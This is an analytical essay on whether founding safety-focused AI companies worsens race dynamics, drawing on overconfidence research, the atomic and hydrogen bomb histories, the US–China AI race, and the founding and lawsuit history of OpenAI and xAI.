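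In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes Camerer and Lovallo's favoured explanation, which they called reference group neglect. Players who had volunteered because they thought they were skilled seemed to forget that the other volunteers also thought themselves skilled. The founder of a safety-minded AI company may make a similar mistake by comparing the company with a typical technology company. It would be fairer to compare it with companies started by other people who were also worried and confident enough to start one.

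Collins also reports a later experiment in which Moore and colleagues varied how difficult the market looked. Too many people entered when it looked easy, but too few did when it looked hard. Building the most advanced AI looks extremely hard, so these experiments don't show that too many people will attempt it. But the case for entering also depends on being more responsible than one's rivals, which may look much easier.

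People also overestimate how likely they are to be pivotal. In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits ran a laboratory election in which voting cost money. They asked players to estimate the chance that their vote would be decisive, and paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. Players who gave higher estimates were more likely to vote, and many kept greatly overestimating their influence as the experiment went on. In the experiments in *On public Opinion Polls*, players overestimated their chance of being pivotal when their side had a slight majority.

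Voters outside the laboratory make a similar mistake, but it may not affect whether they vote. In a field experiment during the 2010 elections for US governors, voters systematically overestimated the chance of a very close result. Polls that showed a narrower or wider margin changed their estimates but not whether they voted.

Founders who justify a company by its chance of being pivotal can't dismiss the error so easily. In the earlier example with 0.8 points of race pressure, entering raised the risk by 0.26 points when the company had a 5 per cent chance of being pivotal. A founder who thought that chance was 10 per cent would calculate that entering lowered the risk by 0.28 points.

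### Needing rivals to be worse

Founders can be overconfident about their own abilities, but the argument for entering also depends on their rivals being worse, which gives them a reason to keep believing that. If the leading rival proved to be just as careful, their company would be one more competitor in a dangerous race, and they would have to admit that leaving their old jobs to start it had made things worse.

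People in this position are prone to motivated reasoning, which means testing unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. They may take one reckless remark by a rival's chief executive as proof of the company's character and dismiss its safety work as publicity. Outsiders can't see most of what a rival does, so such beliefs are hard to disprove. Employees who stop believing them are more likely to leave, so those who remain increasingly agree.

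A moderate exaggeration can change the decision. In the running example, with race pressure at 0.3 points, entering did slightly more good than harm because being pivotal would cut the risk by 10 points. Suppose the founders have overestimated how much worse their rival is, and the cut would be only 5 points. The expected benefit then falls to 0.25 points while the expected harm stays at 0.285, so entering does slightly more harm than good.

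The bias is worse when several companies share it. Suppose one company accepts a 5 per cent risk of disaster from its own system. A rival accepts 6 per cent, because one more point seems worth accepting to keep a worse company from winning. The first company then accepts 7 per cent for the same reason. After ten such increases the risk is 15 per cent, though neither company ever went more than one point above the other.

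Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, raises the related worry that if everyone believed harmful acts were permissible when they made no difference, people would use bad arguments to excuse terrible behaviour. Glover answers that a moral view can consistently require some of its conclusions to stay secret. That does not help an AI company that explains its reasoning in public to attract staff and investors, because its rivals can use the same explanation.

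Some developers really are more reckless than others, so founders may be right about their rivals. But a founder's opinion, even when sincere, is poor evidence of which developers are more reckless.

### Exit conditions and outside review

One safeguard is for founders to write down, before they have investors and employees, what would convince them they were wrong. They might agree to leave the frontier if the leading rival adopts equally strict precautions, if their releases repeatedly prompt competitors to release sooner, or if no competitor has copied any of their safety methods after three years. These conditions test the founders' argument for entering, which a policy about dangerous models mostly does not.

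A company can rewrite its exit conditions when they become inconvenient, and it will probably have a plausible reason, such as a new rival that seems worse than the old one. The conditions are therefore more credible if someone with no shares in the company decides whether it has met them and must consent to any change.

Outside reviewers can also help before a company starts. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse, and to seek outside advice on publishing them. The journals agreed to this after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons.

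The example of the five groups shows how much a similar check might achieve. Suppose each group has its own reviewer, whose estimate is as unreliable as the group's but has an independent error, and the group enters only if both estimates are above zero. The chance that at least one group enters then falls from 84 to 39 per cent if entering is worth −1, but only from 99.7 to 96 per cent if it is worth +1, because another group can still go ahead with a good project that one reviewer wrongly rejects.

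These figures hold only if reviewers make different mistakes from the founders. Founders will tend to ask people they already trust, many of whom share their opinion of the rivals. If each reviewer makes the same error as the group, the chance of harmful entry remains 84 per cent.

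## States that built first for fear of a rival

Historians can sometimes check what a government believed about a rival once the race is over and the archives open, which outsiders can rarely do for an AI founder. The United States built the atomic bomb for fear of Germany and the hydrogen bomb for fear of the Soviet Union, and many of its leaders now want to build advanced AI before China does. Each case raises the questions of whether the rival was really close, whether winning made the builder behave better, and whether its project sped up anyone else's.

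### The German bomb that nobody was building

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to draft (Einstein 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*). Einstein wrote that scientists would almost certainly soon achieve a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. He thought it conceivable, though much less certain, that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. He suggested that the government secure a supply of uranium ore and help speed up the experiments.

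The letter's evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and scientists at a Berlin institute were repeating some of the American experiments. But physicists who had fled Europe had other reasons to worry. German scientists had been the first to split uranium, in 1938. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many of the émigrés thought Germany might be two years ahead and assumed that its best scientists could draw on the full capacity of German industry.

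The fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb was mistaken. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its nuclear research cost about 10 million marks, a two-hundredth of what it spent on the V-2 rocket, and the army gave up the work after an order in December 1941 to stop any research that would not produce results in time for the war. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed deny this, but both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the enormous industrial effort that a bomb required.

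The fear was still reasonable at first. Popp and colleagues think Germany could just possibly have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started in about mid-1940. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have such a weapon was a good reason for the United States to begin work. The case for continuing was weaker once there was evidence that this chance had gone.

Some of that evidence was in German journals held in libraries. During the war these journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain who had helped show that a bomb was feasible, surveyed them early in the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, discussed a German paper on uranium. Its open publication suggested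 that the Germans were far behind, unless it was a trick. Popp and his co-authors accept that a prudent intelligence officer could not have treated any of this as proof.

Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, did not write that the danger seemed definitely over until the mission found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore in a German salt mine in April 1945.

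### Why most of the scientists stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany didn't have one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He already had doubts by then, and in *Rotblat Account* he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

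Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. They most often said they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing forty years later, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so this account is only his impression.

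Rotblat had what amounted to an exit condition and kept to it, but the Manhattan Project had none. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that it had employed about 485,000 people by August 1945, and Popp and colleagues think that its cost had ruled out stopping by 1944. The project also had a new rival, the Soviet Union. When the Alsos mission entered Germany in February 1945, one of its aims was to keep German scientists and uranium out of Soviet hands. In March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant near Berlin in the planned Soviet zone.

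It is hard to say whether the United States winning the race led to a better outcome, because Germany was never in a position to win. Hitler would surely have done worse with a bomb than Roosevelt or Truman. But the United States began its project to deter a German bomb and ended up dropping two bombs on Japan, which was not the rival it had feared. In its favour, it did not use its four-year monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, a plan the Soviets rejected.

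### How the American bomb sped up the Soviet one

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and correctly guessed that the United States had a secret bomb project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. They kept sending material, and in September 1944 the scientific head of the Soviet project was reading a new batch of about 3,000 pages, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*.

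Stalin restarted nuclear research in September 1942 but didn't make the bomb an urgent industrial project until after Hiroshima (Holloway, 2004, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*). In an edict two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all the work under a committee led by Lavrentii Beria, who also oversaw the secret police, and told him to organise more spying on foreign bomb programmes. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project in the late 1940s, many of them prisoners, and the hurry damaged the environment and the workers' health. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

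The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, since it had begun research before anyone knew that a bomb would work. But the American project showed that it could be done, provided much of the information and gave Stalin a reason to hurry. Szilard, who had done much to start the project, warned in a memorandum of March 1945, quoted in the CERN Courier, that the existence of atomic bombs might weaken America's position in the world.

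The project's founders were thinking about their chance of forestalling Hitler, which is *q* in the earlier formula. Most of the race pressure, *a*, fell on a country they were not racing.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led several American scientists and officials to call for a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked for the opinion of its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October, the committee reported that the weapon had a better than even chance of working within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight members present nevertheless opposed an all-out effort to build it.

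They objected to the hydrogen bomb because its power had no upper limit and it would be useful mainly for killing vast numbers of civilians. They didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and adapting those bombs for the battlefield.

Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They accepted that the Soviets might develop it anyway, but said an American programme wouldn't deter them. They argued that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. Someone who reasons like this doesn't need to trust the rival, because they think coming second would be tolerable.

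Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a pledge by other countries not to build it either. Such a pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

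President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. The military chiefs had already told him that American restraint would not stop others from developing the weapon, and that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. According to an aide, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, and when his advisers nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, quoted the aide's account in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

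Truman's question established only that the Soviets could build the bomb. It did not address how soon they would do so, whether an American programme would lead them to build it sooner, or how much danger the United States would face if it waited to find out. A founder who defends a new AI company by saying that somebody will build AI anyway has not answered the same questions.

### Whether restraint could have worked

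The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American nuclear weapons laboratory, later tried to answer them. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compared actual events with two imaginary histories in which the United States held back and the Soviets did not. In both, the Soviets test a bomb partly powered by nuclear fusion in August 1953, as they did in reality, and the Americans immediately start a crash programme. The Soviet bomb was probably smaller than the largest American atomic bomb of the time.

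| | First American hydrogen bomb | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Holding back, most probable case | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Holding back, worst plausible case | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought American restraint would have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, because the American test of 1952 showed that a much better design existed and its radioactive fallout may have contained clues about how to build it. In the worst case, the two countries would have been a few months apart, which would hardly have mattered because it takes years to turn a working prototype into an arsenal. He thought restraint had much less than an even chance of preventing the hydrogen bomb, but that the possibility was worth a small risk.

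Bundy found York convincing on the technology but not on the politics. A president who had held back and then watched the Soviets succeed would have suffered terrible political damage at home. Bundy therefore thought Truman was right, given the choice he had, but he complained that nobody had offered Truman a better one. A ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested, would have allowed theoretical research to continue and would have been fairly easy to police. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi and Rabi to explain their idea, and Bundy believed a ban could have worked only before the first test.

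He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The Soviets began their own high-priority programme at about the same time as the Americans, without apparent hesitation. Holloway, who studied the Soviet side most closely, doubted that a man of Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality" would have answered American restraint with restraint of his own, according to a short notice of Holloway's book in Amok Dispatch.

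On this evidence, Truman's advisers were right that the Soviets would build the bomb, but wrong to think that this settled whether the United States should. The United States would have lost little by making the offer, and York's dates suggest that it could have waited for an answer. Neither country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so there is little sign that the world gained from America's three-year lead.

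### The case for racing China to advanced AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an AI race in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead would have time to stop and fix a dangerous system, while one two months ahead probably wouldn't.

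American politicians of both parties have since taken up the argument, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many examples. The goal of President Trump's AI Action Plan is global dominance. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said that falling behind in AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Dario Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a version of the same fear.

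The safety half of Aschenbrenner's argument has lost influence as the argument has spread. Without it, a lead protects nobody, because the leader will see every precaution as a threat to that lead. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the country must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of its makers. Industry groups have cited the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

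### The case against racing

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson deny that the United States and China are in an AI race, because there is no finish line. In their view, the United States could win permanently only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. An American government that wanted to do any of these things should say so.

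They also argue that a leader in AI helps its rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. York made much the same argument about the 1952 test. In both cases the most valuable secret was that it could be done. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic says that three of them did so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

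Some technologies are harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because success depends on factories and on skills that people can't learn from a paper. They think AI is different, but it also needs huge numbers of those chips.

Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest if AI systems become able to improve themselves, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking, as Aschenbrenner feared. They reply that returns usually diminish and that limited hardware and electricity would hold the leader back until its rivals caught up. They may be right, but a president who saw even a 10 per cent chance of a permanent lead would want more reassurance.

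They have better reason to share the worry, raised earlier, that a country that expects to lose might attack first. Each country's spending also looks like a threat to the other, so governments may start a race by talking about one.

### How close China is to the United States

China is further behind the United States in computing power than talk of a close race suggests. China's Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than America's Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. But China has an advantage in electricity, because it is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States.

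The gap between the two countries' models is smaller, as DeepSeek showed by quickly releasing a model in response to OpenAI's o1. Arbel and Tokson think o1 also moved the contest from chips towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate instead of following.

Chip controls complicate the argument that the United States has to hurry. They lengthen its lead by slowing China, which gives American companies more time for safety work without requiring them to build anything sooner. Controls can also provoke China and encourage it to make better chips of its own. But a government that has them and still won't use any of its lead for safety work is no longer following Aschenbrenner's argument.

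The American and Chinese governments have also talked about the danger, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not try before the first hydrogen bomb. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

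An AI agreement would be harder to check than the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but training a dangerous model inside one, unlike testing a hydrogen bomb, doesn't produce fallout that another country can collect.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

The nuclear cases are good evidence about how governments judge their rivals, and their lessons don't depend on the technology being a bomb. Governments can keep fearing a rival after the evidence no longer supports it, and can direct a project at a new enemy once the original one is gone. When one state succeeds, its rivals also learn what is possible.

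The comparison with the bomb is much less useful for deciding whether to try to win. A bomb mainly threatens the people it is aimed at, and a country that builds one carelessly may poison its own workers but will not usually destroy itself. An AI system that escapes human control would threaten its maker as much as anyone else. The American arsenal could deter a Soviet attack, but owning a second AI system would not deter one that had escaped.

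Suppose that if the United States races, it has a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence before China, but a 20 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds. If it takes more care, its chance of being first falls to 70 per cent and its risk of losing control falls to 10 per cent. China's risk of losing control is 30 per cent either way.

| | Someone loses control | China wins and keeps control |
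|---|---:|---:|
| The United States races | 21% | 7% |
| The United States takes more care | 16% | 21% |

If the United States were building a bomb, with no danger of losing control of it, racing would be the better choice unless it provoked China. With AI, taking more care lowers the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points but raises the chance that China wins and keeps control of its AI by 14. Racing is then worthwhile only if such a victory would be more than about 36 per cent as bad as losing control. If American caution also led China to reduce its own risk of losing control to 20 per cent, that threshold would rise to about 47 per cent. On these numbers, someone who thinks that losing control means human extinction would choose to race only if they thought Chinese rule would be very bad.

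The advisers of 1949 thought the United States could safely come second because it already had enough atomic bombs to strike back. It still has a nuclear arsenal. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even a very advanced AI could disable Chinese nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to any network. If American forces are equally hard to disable, a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous but survivable, and the United States has more time than its leaders say. If superintelligence could make American nuclear weapons useless, the argument the advisers gave Truman would not apply to AI.

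## OpenAI and xAI as counterweights to larger rivals

OpenAI's founders feared Google, which had bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, opened his "Manhattan Project" email to Elon Musk by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he wanted someone to develop it before Google did. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives* (2024) reproduces this email and many others made public by Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog.

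Altman covered premises 1 and 2 in a few lines. He argued only that somebody would build AI some day, which is the weak reading of premise 1. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation." Neither of them asked whether a new competitor would make Google hurry.

Altman gave more thought to premise 4, that the entrant would use its influence well. He proposed that a nonprofit foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. That November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

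### Why Musk feared DeepMind

Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark.

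This is one man's memory of a private quarrel, but if it is accurate, it is a good reason to worry about Page. It reveals little about Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and came to worry the founders more. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Readers of Habryka's archive wondered what Hassabis had done to deserve this. One suggested that the real concern was Google's ownership, and another pointed out that Hassabis had been a champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and betraying alliances.

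Altman and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to "avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI (2024). The announcement may still have worked, since Musk thought the whole point of the launch was to attract talent.

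DeepMind seems to have reacted immediately to OpenAI's launch in December 2015, competing for researchers before OpenAI had built anything. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

### The odds that Musk gave

Musk told the new staff that their rivals had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds. He later gave more specific estimates, though of different things.

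| When | What Musk was estimating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | The chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind", two or three years later | Probably above 10%, perhaps not above 50% |
| 2017 | The chance that efforts to make AI safe succeed | "Maybe" 5 to 10% |
| February 2018 | The chance of becoming a counterweight to Google with Tesla's backing | Small, but not zero |
| December 2018 | The chance of OpenAI being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources | "0%. Not 1%" |

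Musk gave the 2017 figure to staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company. It was about making AI safe, which is a much bigger task than keeping up with Google, so it wasn't a forecast of OpenAI's commercial chances. None of the four figures is an estimate of q, the chance that OpenAI would be pivotal, because a company can be relevant without changing how AI turns out.

In his December 2018 email, Musk said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately to matter, and that even several hundred million wouldn't be enough. He could have written the same email if he thought OpenAI had a 20 per cent chance of getting that money and a 25 per cent chance of mattering if it did, which would have made its overall chance 5 per cent.

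His co-founders were more hopeful. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Six months later Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, which it did not do.

Musk also had a rule that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible for a company that wants to avoid complacency, but it is a bad way to decide whether to enter a race, because it makes premise 2 look stronger than the evidence justifies. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* recounts that he repeated the rule soon after the 0 per cent email, this time to argue that OpenAI was falling further behind. The fear of DeepMind that had helped persuade him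 to found OpenAI later helped convince him that it was hopeless.

### How a weak competitor can help the leader

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI work at Tesla, warned Musk that the plan could backfire. He thought OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. But it was publishing its research, so Google could copy any advance and apply it on a far larger scale. OpenAI might therefore be making things worse by helping its rival "for free".

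This had already happened at least once. In July 2017 Sutskever reported, as good news, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated characters to run and jump over obstacles. In the earlier formula, q is near zero for a company like this, but the company still adds to a, the harm it does when it isn't pivotal.

The founders had heard a related warning in January 2016, when someone whose name is redacted in the court documents told Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Becoming less open later addressed the danger of giving a finished system to someone reckless, but OpenAI would still help Google in the meantime.

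### The fear that one founder would take control

By mid-2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. He said his control would "change quickly" and that he eventually wanted about a quarter of the votes on a board of 16.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they didn't believe he would give up control. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated the job. They pointed out that all of them had feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive.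 They admitted that the prospect of getting rich within two or three years had kept them from raising the problem sooner.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board the following February. The founders had set out to stop one person from controlling AGI, but within two years they had nearly given that control to someone else. Premise 4 depends on the entrant's character, and the people who knew this entrant best were unsure of it.

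In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better than even chance of success within two years. This is the kind of exit condition discussed earlier, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough, and it had been founded on distrust of the leading rival. According to people familiar with the talks, OpenAI did offer DeepMind a joint venture in advanced AI around 2019, but Hassabis declined.

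### What happened to the nonprofit

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment in the first round. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and directors with a financial stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. (Holden Karnofsky was one of the directors.)

The board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, then a director, later described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever had sent the board a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, hoping to keep the company from being destroyed, and that Toner was among the directors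 who left. Altman denies being dishonest and testified that the board gave him little explanation.

OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman only at the risk of losing the company. OpenAI has since restructured so that the nonprofit's board no longer has sole control of the business, according to Fortune (2026). Investors valued the business at $852 billion by the time of the trial.

Altman's defence is that OpenAI had no other way to raise the money. He told Musk so in 2022, when Musk complained of a "bait and switch", and at the trial he said OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity". The defence is plausible, since Musk had also said OpenAI needed billions. But if it is true, the founders could keep competing only by weakening the structure meant to make them safer than Google.

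### What the trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Quartz (2026) reports that he asked the court to remove them and to send more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

Musk and Altman both claimed the original motive. Musk said he had wanted an open-source nonprofit because that was the opposite of Google. Altman said the founders had believed that nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while in control of it, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk left because he lost confidence in OpenAI, and that the 0 per cent email was "burned into my memory", but that email came ten months after Musk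 left the board.

On 18 May the nine jurors found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). The emails remain better evidence of the founders' motives than the testimony, because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit.

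### How the forecasts compare with what happened

Musk's 0 per cent forecast applied only if OpenAI didn't get a dramatic change in resources. It did get one, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong. In March 2019, less than three months after Musk's email, Altman told him that OpenAI was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Readers of Habryka's archive think Musk's mistake was failing to foresee that Microsoft would want to invest. He also seems to have given too much weight to Karpathy's count of research papers, in which Google was far ahead.

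OpenAI then put pressure on its rivals by releasing the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, an effect that the founding emails don't discuss. According to the biographer Sebastian Mallaby, whose remarks Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarises, DeepMind had hesitated to release chatbots because of their toxic and false answers, as had Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders had founded. Hassabis felt that his rivals had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". Google announced a chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023. Google's Gemini later pushed OpenAI into a "code red" to keep up, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

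OpenAI was almost certainly pivotal for the timing of the race. Another company might have released a popular chatbot within a year or two, but Google would probably have had longer to prepare. Whether OpenAI will be pivotal for the risk of catastrophe is still unknown.

For a founder estimating expected value today, this history is encouraging about q and discouraging about a. OpenAI became far more influential than Musk expected, but the clearest effect of its influence was to make its main rival hurry. Its success does not show that low odds are usually too pessimistic. People study OpenAI because it succeeded, and even if estimates of a 5 per cent chance are accurate, about one in twenty such ventures will succeed.

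### Whether one leading project would have been safer

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2025 that OpenAI's founders had wrecked a better plan. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, he said Hassabis had intended to use Google's resources to reach AGI first, then use the lead to make it safe. In Kokotajlo's account, Musk, Altman and Sutskever started OpenAI because they didn't trust Hassabis with so much power.

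The formal models described earlier give this argument some support, because a developer with a large lead is freer to take precautions. With ChatGPT, a competitor removed that freedom in practice. But the plan also had two weaknesses unrelated to OpenAI.

Hassabis might not have been free to use the lead for safety, since Google owned his laboratory. Mallaby writes that he and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried for three years to buy DeepMind back, with an offer of $1 billion in backing, but Google refused. The lead might have disappeared anyway. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in pre-trial testimony that the company had been following DeepMind's breakthroughs and waiting to see how it could take part. Microsoft was rich enough to build a rival without Altman or Musk, though it might have started later.

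The founders replied that concentrated power was the greater danger. In answers he drafted for a magazine in 2016, Brockman wrote that if many AI systems had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. A reader of the email archive objects that giving AGI to many people makes it likely that at least one of them will lose control of it or misuse it, and would prefer a single project in responsible hands.

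Whether a single careful project or several competitors would be better depends on the technology. A single project is better if AI makes attack much easier than defence, or if safety is so hard that every extra developer adds another chance of disaster. Several competitors are better if safety turns out to be manageable, because the main danger is then what the owner does with a working system. The founders hardly discussed which case was more likely. They were also comparing Google with an ideal OpenAI, and their 2017 letter to Musk shows how quickly the real OpenAI came close to the same concentration of control.

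OpenAI achieved part of its aim, because Google does not have advanced AI to itself. But its charter also promised to avoid unduly concentrating power, and a handful of companies now hold most of the power in AI.

### xAI, the counterweight to the counterweight

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, and that July he launched xAI. At the launch he said he would pause AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic. He also argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would be safe, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Kyle Kosic, who joined from OpenAI, gave a reason much like OpenAI's own, telling Fortune (2023) that the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

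Kosic's reason was weaker in 2023 than it had been in 2015. A new lab in 2015 could help break a monopoly, but xAI was joining Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in an existing race, so it could do much less to spread power out. In October 2024, while raising billions for xAI, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2024). That is roughly a baseline risk, and it gives no reason to think that xAI would reduce it.

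In his 2026 testimony, Musk said AI could end up "killing us all" unless people who wanted to profit from it had no part in it. He later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports. xAI was therefore unsafe by his own standard. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk may be opportunistic, or he may sincerely trust only himself, but the effect on the race is the same.

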